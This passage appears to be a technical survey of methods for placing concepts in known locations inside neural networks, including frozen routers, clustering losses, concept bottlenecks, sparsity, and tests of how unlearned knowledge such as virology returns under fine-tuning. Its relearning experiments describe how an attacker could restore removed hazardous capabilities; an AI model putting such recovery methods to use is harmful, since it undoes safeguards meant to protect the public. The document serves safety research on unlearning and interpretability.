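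This test is strict because replacing even one expert counts as a change. If each of eight experts had an independent 95 percent chance of staying, the full set would stay the same only about 66 percent of the time. An expert could therefore keep its general specialty while the exact sets change. That may explain why other studies, which Bandarkar and colleagues cite, found that specialization appears quite early in pretraining.

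Xu and colleagues also randomized the router's choices at different points in training. Doing this after 1,000 steps did little harm, presumably because the experts were still very similar. Doing it later sharply increased the loss. By then the experts depended on receiving particular kinds of token, so a changing router could disrupt what they had learned.

To avoid this, the researchers trained a small separate network, Grouter, to imitate the router in the first mixture-of-experts layer of a fully trained model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. They chose the first layer because routing fluctuates more in deeper ones. They then froze Grouter and used it as the router for every mixture-of-experts layer of a new model. Grouter takes the text as input instead of the new model's hidden states, so changes in those states can't affect its routing.

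With this method, a model with 550 million parameters needed only 23.3 percent as much data as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model to reach the same validation loss. The quality of the fixed assignment seems to matter, because a plain static assignment caused much larger swings in gradient size than Grouter did. A poor assignment chosen by hand might therefore make training less stable.

Freezing the router keeps assignments stable, since the same text always goes to the same experts. An engineer could run Grouter before training the new model and list the experts that will process passages about diamonds. This is the closest a learned router comes to giving a concept a known location in advance. But freezing the router fixes only the route through the network. The parameters inside each expert keep changing, so the direction that encodes "diamond" can still move. The attention layers may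 also hold part of the concept, and the chosen experts will process many other things.

### A loss that rewards separable clusters

A designer can encourage an ordinary network to form modules that hardly interact, instead of sending inputs to different modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks often divide into clusters more cleanly than randomly initialized ones. It also introduced ways to encourage such clusters in small networks with little loss of accuracy.

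Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, developed a simpler measure. They divide a layer's input and output neurons into k clusters and calculate what share of the squared weights stays within a cluster:

C = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² · I(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, and I(i, j) is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with one of each per cluster. The two weights within clusters are each 3, and the two between clusters are each 1. Then C = (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. A value of 1 means the clusters are completely separate, and random weights give about 1/k.

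Training then minimizes

L = L_task − λC

where L_task is the ordinary loss and λ sets how strongly training favors separation. The researchers tried clustering algorithms to choose the starting clusters, but the benefits disappeared after training. They therefore cut each layer into four equal blocks of neighboring neurons.

The loss separated these blocks very well. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C for four clusters rose from 0.24 before fine-tuning, about what random weights would give, to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

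When a language model of this kind reads "The ring held a diamond," all four clusters run on every word. Each cluster works almost independently within a clustered weight matrix, but the results return to the shared residual stream, where later layers can combine them. A person knows exactly where each cluster is but not what it will learn. The formula for C contains no labels, so swapping the contents of two equal-sized clusters throughout the network would not change its value.

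Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters made networks easier to study. For each of the ten labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they removed connections that contributed nothing to recognizing that label, and the remaining connections formed a circuit. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61.25 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one. The loss had directly discouraged only 1,024 connections in a network of 271,424 parameters, so their removal alone can't explain the difference, and the rest of the network must have changed as well.

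The clusterability loss did not make the clusters more specialized. The researchers ran the image network with only one cluster on, then with only that cluster off. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, as a module for that concept would be, but blocks of the ordinary network also specialized in particular labels. In Gemma, a larger language model that they fine-tuned on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialization by category with or without the loss.

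The truck result would have been easy to misread without the comparison to an ordinary network. Clean separation means that modules exchange little information within a layer, but they may not specialize in different subjects, because four separate clusters could each learn a little about everything. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may operate at the wrong level of detail.

The effect on performance also varied. A small transformer with completely separate clusters learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly. The clustered image network scored above 95 percent on every label, though presumably on training images, since such a small network would normally do much worse on new ones. The paper concludes that clustering did not reduce overall performance, but in its chemistry experiment the clustered Gemma model did worse than the ordinary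 one.

A network is likely to lose some capacity as its clusters become completely separate. If k equal clusters exchange nothing, a layer keeps only 1/k of its connections, or a quarter with four clusters. Golechha and colleagues also argue that a clustered layer can represent far fewer features. Leaving out constants, they estimate that a layer of n neurons has room for about eⁿ nearly perpendicular directions, while k separate clusters have room for about k·e^(n/k). The second estimate counts only directions that lie within one cluster. A later layer that takes input from all the clusters could still use directions that span several of them, so the real loss may be smaller.

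### Named units for named concepts

A concept bottleneck gives the designer more control. Each unit in one layer stands for a concept the designer has named, and training pushes the unit to match examples labeled for that concept. In a strict bottleneck, later layers receive only these units' outputs. Developers first used this design mainly to explain classifiers, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to language models that classify and generate text. Its method doesn't need another language model, such as GPT-4, to label every example, and it works on classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples.

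Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a jewelry review is positive. The review reads "The ring was beautiful, but the diamond fell out." The bottleneck might give "praises the appearance" a score of 0.9 and "reports a defect" a score of 0.8. If the final layer gives these concepts weights of 1 and −2, the result is

1 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.7

and the classifier calls the review negative. A person knows before training which unit will hold which concept, and can change a score by hand to see how the decision changes.

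The layers before the bottleneck are ordinary, so they may represent a concept, such as a defect, in many places before passing the result to that concept's unit. Setting the unit to zero should stop the concept from affecting the decision, but it doesn't remove the concept from the network. The bottleneck fixes where the output depends on the concept, which would be enough for monitoring or steering but not for deletion.

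Even this holds only if the units encode nothing else. Suppose a third unit should show whether a review mentions a diamond, and any score above 0.5 counts as yes. For reviews that mention one, training could produce a score of 0.8 when the review is positive and 0.9 when it is negative. Both scores correctly indicate a diamond, but a final layer that calculates 17 − 20c from the score c gets 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The unit now encodes the review's sentiment as well as its named concept, so setting the score to exactly 1 would change both at once.

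Researchers call this problem leakage (unrelated to leakage in gradient routing). Forcing each unit to output only 0 or 1 removes the extra decimal places, but several units can still encode extra information together. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites attempts to measure leakage with information theory and to eliminate it from bottlenecks with binary units.

Training tends to produce leakage because a short list of concepts seldom contains everything a task needs. The problem is much greater for a model that writes text, since predicting the next word requires grammar, style and many facts. A designer can add a side channel of unnamed units for this information, but the side channel may also learn the named concepts, in which case changing a named unit may have little effect. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also cites work on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability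 in models with such a channel.

How much accuracy to give up depends on the purpose. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper that surveys ways to design concepts into language models, does not recommend a single method for every application. It notes that developers differ in how much computing power they have, how much they need to audit a finished model and how far they are willing to change its architecture.

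A bottleneck would be a natural design to try for a goal-relevant concept. An agent in the gridworld described earlier could have one set of units for the diamond's position and another for the ghost's, with every move depending only on those units. Changing the diamond's recorded position should then send the agent to a different square. A simple test for leakage would be to run the agent in two gridworlds that differ only in a detail that no unit is named for, such as whether a square is supervised. If the agent behaved differently in the two, the units would be carrying information that their names don't describe.

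## Sparse weights and sparse activations

Sparsity methods limit how many connections a network has, or how many of its neurons can be active at once, so that each neuron has fewer functions. Unlike a concept bottleneck, which gives each concept its own unit, they don't require a designer to name the concepts and supply labeled examples. Most researchers use them to make networks easier to understand, and any localization of concepts is a by-product.

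### Superposition

A single neuron in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network that shows how this works. It compresses a list of concepts x into a shorter list of activations h, then tries to recover the concepts:

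h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a weight matrix, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts: diamond, ghost and wall. Training could space them evenly around a circle, with diamond at (1, 0), ghost at (−0.5, 0.87) and wall at (−0.5, −0.87). If b is zero, the network recovers the following:

| Present | Activations | Diamond | Ghost | Wall |
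|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ghost | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond and ghost | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers any single concept perfectly and makes errors only when several occur together. If concepts seldom occur together, sharing neurons causes few errors, but it still makes localization difficult. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the diamond but also lowers the reading for a ghost or a wall from 1 to 0.75.

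According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), this model can keep the directions of all its concepts perpendicular if it represents no more concepts than it has neurons. Beyond that number, some must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that real networks also use superposition, but says it is much less certain that they arrange concepts in such neat shapes.

The matrix W in this example has five nonzero weights. With three neurons and only three nonzero weights, the network could represent all three concepts by giving each its own neuron. The network also needs enough neurons, because with two neurons and three weights, it could still represent the ghost as +1 and the wall as −1 on the same neuron. Designers therefore make a network wider as they make it sparser.

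### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied this idea to language models trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

After every training step, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use and usually reduces the number kept over the first half of the run. Suppose a matrix has weights of 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.003 and can keep two. The last two become zero, but they still receive gradients. If the next step moves the third weight from 0 to 0.03 and leaves the others unchanged, the method keeps the third weight and sets the 0.02 to zero. Training can therefore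 change which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket. They gave every node a mask that could switch it off, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. A node that is off stays at its average activation, which disturbs the network less than setting it to zero. A second round of training left the weights alone and adjusted only the masks, to minimize

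task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact made the model much worse at the circuit's task. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits.

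### A circuit for closing quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains in plain terms how one model produces the matching mark.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer process each token. The quote detector is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and the quote classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

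An attention head in layer 10 then carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head calculates a weighted average of numbers, called values, from earlier positions, giving more weight to positions whose "key" better matches the current position's "query". In this circuit, the query is nearly constant, the detector supplies the key, and the classifier supplies the value.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at the three tokens after it. The opening mark then gets a weight of

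e⁴/(e⁴ + 3) ≈ 0.95

If the classifier gives it a value of +1 and the other tokens 0, the head outputs about 0.95, which favors a double mark. For a single mark, the output is −0.95.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also take part in other computations. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data.

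A second circuit distinguishes nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and lead to mistakes. The complete model did often close long nested lists incorrectly, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the complete model does.

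### Whether pruning finds the right circuit

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the network it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. On one of three tasks, though, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

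Drori then tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when." Pruning still found a circuit that did this more than 95 percent of the time. The circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she." In other circuits, individual nodes represented something different after pruning than they had in the full model.

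Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged," where the next word should be "him," referring to Leo. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could use the shortcut of predicting the pronoun that did not match the second name. Drori pruned the same trained model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The complete model gave it an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it was not relying on the shortcut.

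Drori notes that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which usually gave smaller circuits but possibly less faithful ones. Still, anyone trying to remove or monitor a concept could easily pick the wrong nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time in the complete model, without pruning it. They set a weight to zero, found the text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25 percent. A rule that covered more than half of the text did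 not count.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed the test on text that the language model had not seen. In Drori's sparse model, 9.6 percent did. The figures for two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. One weight in OpenAI's model mattered almost only at the Python keywords "import" and "from."

This supports the claim that sparse training gives individual weights clearer roles, though most weights still had no reliable rule. The rules seldom used more than two or three neighboring tokens, and they could not express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. The test could detect a weight for the word "diamond," but probably not one for the concept of a diamond however it is described.

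### What weight sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is by far the largest increase in computation of any method discussed so far. It corresponds to a compute ratio between 0.001 and 0.01, whereas GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories.

Training with sparse weights is inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics processors multiply large, solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units and about 60 trillion on its other units. Developers can either use the matrix units and multiply all the zeros too, or skip the zeros and use the slower units. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that scattered weights can never match the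 efficiency of dense ones, even on specially designed chips.

They also could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this problem as unsolved.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Because of this, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' hidden states before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns a dense hidden state into a sparse one, and a decoder that does the reverse.

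The method trains the sparse model to predict text and each bridge to translate accurately in both directions. It also trains hybrids of the two models to match the dense model's predictions. In a hybrid, one model runs the early layers, a bridge translates the hidden state, and the other model runs the remaining layers.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel of the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, intended to make the model treat a line starting with "return" as if it started with "while," had a weaker effect.

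A bridge doesn't change where the dense model stores anything. The single channel corresponds to a direction spread across many entries of the dense model's hidden state, so a bridge is closer to a good probe than to localization. Further training of the dense model could probably make the bridge outdated, as happened to the frozen probes in Duan's tests.

Bridges could still help researchers study goals. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of tasks that involve deception, refusal or goal-seeking. So far they have tried only punctuation tasks. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the circuitry for a system's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

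### Limiting how many neurons are active

A network can keep all its weights and still use only a few neurons at a time. The oldest way to encourage this is an L1 penalty like the one in the MNIST experiment:

L = L_task + λ Σ |hᵢ|

Suppose a concept is represented by an activation vector of length 1. If the vector lies on a single neuron, the absolute values of its activations sum to 1. If it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each activation is 0.1 and the sum is 10. A penalty on this sum therefore favors giving the concept its own neuron. However, a network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the weights that read them, which leaves the concepts as mixed as before.

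Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function instead, which is the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Their function, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Because the softmax weights add up to 1 across the layer, neurons with large inputs suppress the others. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of their original length. A concept spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength.

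In blinded tests, people could understand substantially more of the neurons in SoLU models, and performance hardly suffered. But Elhage and colleagues also found evidence that SoLU hid some features while making others clearer. Small activations can still carry information because a later normalization step can enlarge them again, so a person who inspected only the strongly active neurons would miss that information. This may be worse for localization than a network whose features are visibly mixed across neurons, since a concept can seem to be in one place while part of it is somewhere less visible.

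A stricter method sets all but the K largest activations to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did this in the MLPs of a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer of the main model had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active for each token. One neuron responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

To measure how understandable the neurons were, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most. The language model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples, a test on which random guessing would score 0.5.

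| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

The sparse model thus needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model to predict text equally well. Over the 35 models they trained, Korznikov and colleagues found that loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M measures the layer's width. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That is a mild price compared with weight sparsity, but the formula comes from very small models. In the widest and sparsest one, 22.9 percent of the neurons were almost never active.

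To observe superposition directly, the researchers also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. On average, a dense neuron drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they," and expressions of time, so ablating it would affect all three at once.

A mixture-of-experts model with many small experts comes close to selecting individual neurons. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a way to make sparse models larger, because such architectures already make the MLP 8 to 64 times as wide without a proportional rise in computation. But they cite evidence that the units in current mixture-of-experts models still respond to several unrelated things. Small experts would probably need further pressure to specialize, and Gao and colleagues propose combining them with sparse weights.

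Ordinary networks may need less special training for sparsity than researchers in this area assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the MLP neurons of ordinary language models with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features. They found that the models' computations could be described as sparsely with neurons as with these features. A behavior can therefore depend on relatively few neurons even in a dense model, though those neurons may also serve other functions.

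### Charging for the length of a connection

An earlier method also tried to control where related neurons are. In brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, every neuron has a position in space and long connections cost more than short ones. In simplified form, the loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. If λ is 1, a weight of 0.5 costs 2 over a distance of 4 and only 0.5 over a distance of 1. Training therefore tends to remove long connections and gather neurons that work together into visible modules.

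This gives a designer slightly more influence over location than ordinary sparsity does. If the output for "go to the diamond" is at the left end of the last layer, the neurons that contribute to it should form nearby. But the penalty doesn't specify what those neurons represent, and a module in a hidden layer far from the fixed inputs and outputs could form in several places with a similar penalty.

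### A small place that nobody chose

Sparsity can confine a concept to a few neurons that people can interpret, but it doesn't determine which ones. The quote detector in OpenAI's model happened to be neuron 985. Swapping it with another neuron in the same layer, along with both neurons' connections, would leave the loss and the number of zeros unchanged. A training run that starts from different random weights may well put the detector somewhere else.

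Sparsity could nonetheless make a concept more stable within a single run. The 60-degree rotation in the earlier example of drift would raise the concept's L1 penalty from 1 to about 1.37, so training would push it back. A limit on nonzero weights has a similar effect, since a layer that read the concept through one weight would need two after the rotation. This works only while later training keeps the penalty or limit, and it doesn't prevent another neuron from gradually coming to represent the concept instead.

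These experiments do not show how often that happens. Gao and colleagues compared training seeds (the random starting points) only by the loss on individual tokens, not by where circuits formed. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of their models from the same seed. Drori's 100 runs all pruned the same trained model, so they show that the search is unreliable but not whether the concept's place would change. Korznikov and colleagues did release checkpoints from every tenth of training, so someone could follow a neuron, such as the one for loud noises, and see when its meaning settles.

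Two findings indirectly suggest that more training can alter a sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improved their models' predictions but generally made the pruned circuits larger. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made the attention connections sparse in GPT-2, an existing dense model. On two tasks, the most important attention heads and connections after this training overlapped only partly with those in the original model, though more than expected by chance. This training was meant to reorganize the network, so ordinary fine-tuning of an already sparse model might change its circuits much less.

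## What continued training does to a localized concept

Before deploying a pretrained language model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. They often also use reinforcement learning to improve its answers, and they may update the model again after release. If they publish the parameters, other people can fine-tune it too. During this further training, a concept may lose the known place it had at the end of pretraining.

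If the developer deleted the designated parameters, further training may bring the removed concept back. If the developer kept them, perhaps to monitor the concept or to give some users access to it, further training may spread the concept to other parameters. Researchers have run several experiments measuring how fast removed knowledge returns, but they have hardly tested whether knowledge stays in place in a model that keeps the designated parameters.

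### How fast removed knowledge returns

A model that predicts biology articles badly may lack the knowledge or merely fail to use it, and a relearning test helps to show which. Shilov and colleagues tested their Wikipedia models by fine-tuning every parameter on an equal mix of biology and other articles, and counting the steps until each model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. For comparison, they also tested a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce corrupted hidden states on the data it should forget and normal ones on everything else. The last column of the table compares the amount of biology text each model needed with the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training set.

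| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens | Share of original biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

RMU had mostly hidden the model's knowledge of biology, since a tenth of the original material was enough to restore it. The SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that material, as much as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

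The number of steps to full recovery is an insensitive measure of how much capability remained in a network, as the two-parameter network from earlier sections shows. Its output is a + b and its target is 1. Suppose the developer has deleted a, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 retrains b until the output is within 0.05 of the target. This takes 29 steps if b starts at 0 and 22 if b starts at 0.5, so leaving half the capability in the network shortens recovery by only a quarter. Similarly, the difference in what remained after SGTM and after weak filtering could be larger than the small gap in their recovery times suggests. The early steps are a better indicator, and for the first 150 of them the SGTM model was worse at biology than even the strictly filtered one.

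SGTM also made the model slightly worse at everything else, which may explain part of that lead. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose loss on general text matched the SGTM model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model's recovery converged with that of the matched weakly filtered model. The test supports the claim that SGTM removes biology about as thoroughly as filtering, but not that it does much better.

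### A fixed budget of removed material

Roland and colleagues reversed the test by giving each model the same small amount of removed material and measuring how much it recovered. They fine-tuned the models trained on children's stories for 75 steps with 128 passages from each removed topic. The table shows compute ratios on those topics.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
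| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The GRAM and filtered models each gained about 0.09, so the core of the GRAM model had little advantage over a network that had never seen the topics. The model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on forget data, recovered almost completely.

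A low score after fine-tuning is not always a good result, since a model may relearn a topic slowly because it is bad at English. This happened with DEMix, the design with a separate expert for each source. Its score rose only from 0.26 to 0.30, but it also scored just 0.25 on general stories, where GRAM scored 0.94.

Resistance to relearning also depended on how much the modules shared with the core. The ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 when batches from the specialist topics never updated the core and 0.97 when they always did. Updating the core on every such batch made GRAM models better at everything, but it also made the removed topics easy to recover.

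The researchers fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens per subject, or 1.3 percent of what the ordinary model was trained on. They went over this sample up to 200 times and kept the best result. The ablated GRAM model again resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, while fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect someone with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model.

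Larger models resisted relearning better. With GRAM, LoRA and filtering alike, the ratio after fine-tuning was high in the smallest model, at 50 million parameters, and moved closer to the ratio before fine-tuning as models grew to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that much of this trend probably comes from the design of the test, which kept the fine-tuning sample the same size while the training data grew with the model. The sample of half a million tokens was about 22 percent of the virology text for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest. An attacker who can afford to fine-tune a 5-billion-parameter model can probably also find more than half a million tokens about viruses.

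### Weaker evidence from the first system

Expand-Route-Ablate did less well in relearning tests than its successors. Cloud and colleagues retrained their small story models on 64 stories about trees and forests and recorded the lowest loss each model reached on other such stories. When every forget story had a label, the filtered model resisted retraining best, and retraining undid most of RMU's effect. The routed model still had a higher loss than the RMU model, but not after the researchers corrected for the general damage that routing had done. Routing was therefore no more robust in this case than RMU, which others have found easy to reverse. Combining routing with RMU worked better than either alone. When some forget stories had no label, the routed model resisted retraining better than the filtered one.

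The virology test used a larger model but a much weaker attack of 20 retraining steps on two biology texts. The claim of robust removal is based on the remaining increases in loss, 0.182 on biology and 0.032 on web text. At those levels, the repair and retraining had undone 89 percent of the damage on biology and 98 percent on web text.

The difference suggests that the model lost something specific to biology. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained without virology from the start, so it's unclear whether 0.182 is most of the gap that complete removal would have left or only a small part. Training on two texts also doesn't show how much a determined person could recover by training on two thousand.

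### Relearning a series of novels

Ghosal and colleagues made the missing comparison in their Harry Potter experiment. They trained one model on web text and the seven books, assigning the books their own sinks, and another model of the same size on web text alone. They then switched off the books' sinks, fine-tuned both models on part of the books and measured the loss on held-out passages.

The two models learned at nearly the same rate. An ordinary model treated with NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability a model gives to the text it is meant to forget, lost the benefit within 10 steps. The researchers also searched automatically for short prompts that would make the models reproduce passages from the books. With the sinks off, the NULLs model was about as hard to exploit as the model that had never seen the books.

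This is strong evidence that the shared backbone held little information specific to the books. But the test assumes that the attacker leaves the sinks off, and switching them back on would be far easier than fine-tuning.

All of these tests start after removal, so they measure only how much the rest of the network lacked at that moment. They don't measure whether some of the knowledge would have spread beyond the block if the developer had kept it and trained the whole model for another month. If it had spread, deleting the block at the end of the month would have removed less.

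### Lifting the masks

Roland and colleagues say it is an open problem how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Either could strengthen the separation or erode it. Ghosal and colleagues raise the same question about NULLs and suggest adding a loss term that preserves the existing placement, an approach the next section covers.

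Developers could keep routing during this later training, but they would need labels for the new data. A Wikipedia article usually has one main topic, but a conversation with a vaccine researcher may mix virology with statistics, grammar and politeness, and a reward for the whole answer doesn't show which of these led to it. Removing the masks and training the whole network would be much simpler, provided the concept stayed where it was.

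The two-parameter network shows how it might not. This is only an illustration, and real networks may behave differently. Suppose routing has worked perfectly, so that a = 1 and b = 0. The developer now lifts the mask and continues training with a weight decay of 0.01, which shrinks each parameter slightly all the time. For very small steps, the parameters change at these rates:

da/dt = −(a + b − 1) − 0.01a

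db/dt = −(a + b − 1) − 0.01b

The term from the loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The gap a − b then shrinks at a rate of 0.01 times its size, which gives

a − b = e^(−0.01t)

The gap halves about every 69 units of time. Meanwhile, the output settles at 2/2.01, or about 0.995, and stays there.

| Time | a | b | Output | Output after ablating a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
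| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.25 |
| 139 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.995 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.995 | 0.47 |

Weight decay shrinks *a* faster than *b* because *a* is larger. The loss then pulls the sum back toward 1 by raising both parameters equally, so *b* gains some of what *a* lost. Someone who watched only the output would see a change of half a percent, even though almost half the capability had moved out of the designated parameter.

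How fast this would happen depends on the learning rate. With AdamW, if both parameters receive the same gradients, the gap between them shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the peak settings Shilov and colleagues used for their smaller models, the gap would halve in about 1,400 steps. With the same weight decay and a learning rate near 0.00001, which is often used in fine-tuning, halving it would take almost 700,000 steps, far more than most developers would run. This erosion is therefore mainly a concern for long continued pretraining.

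New material can spread a concept much faster. Suppose the target rises from 1 to 2 because the model has more to learn about the same subject. Even without weight decay, gradient descent raises both parameters by 0.5, to a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. Everything the network learned before is still in a, but ablating a now leaves a quarter of the total.

### Why the concept might stay

Adding two numbers leaves out how a unit's current weights affect its learning speed in a real network. A unit in an MLP has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight u. If we ignore the activation function, it contributes w·u to the output for an input of 1. Gradient descent changes that contribution at a rate proportional to w² + u², so units that already contribute a lot learn faster.

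If the designated unit has w = u = 1 and another unit has w = 0.1 and u = 0, their rates are 2 and 0.01, so the designated unit takes about 99.5 percent of any new learning. Weight decay no longer spreads the concept either, because the larger weights shrink more but also receive larger gradients that make up for it. With a weight decay of 0.01 and a target of 1, the output settles at 0.99, and the other unit supplies only about 0.0025 of it.

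This is absorption continuing after masking ends. It fits the earlier finding by Shilov and colleagues that unmasked Spanish text produced gradients mainly in the designated parameters. If that remained true during further training, new Spanish text would mostly strengthen the block that already held Spanish.

But they measured the gradients of one finished model and did not train it further. The size of a gradient is also a poor guide to how far Adam will move a parameter, because Adam evens out the step sizes. In the example above, the other unit's outgoing weight would at first move as fast as the designated unit's weights under Adam, and the unit would account for about 5 percent of the new learning instead of 0.5 percent. A network has many such units, and with 31 of them for each designated one, they would together account for about 13 percent under plain gradient descent and about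 61 percent under Adam. These figures describe only the start of training on a very simple network, but they show that the choice of optimizer could decide the outcome.

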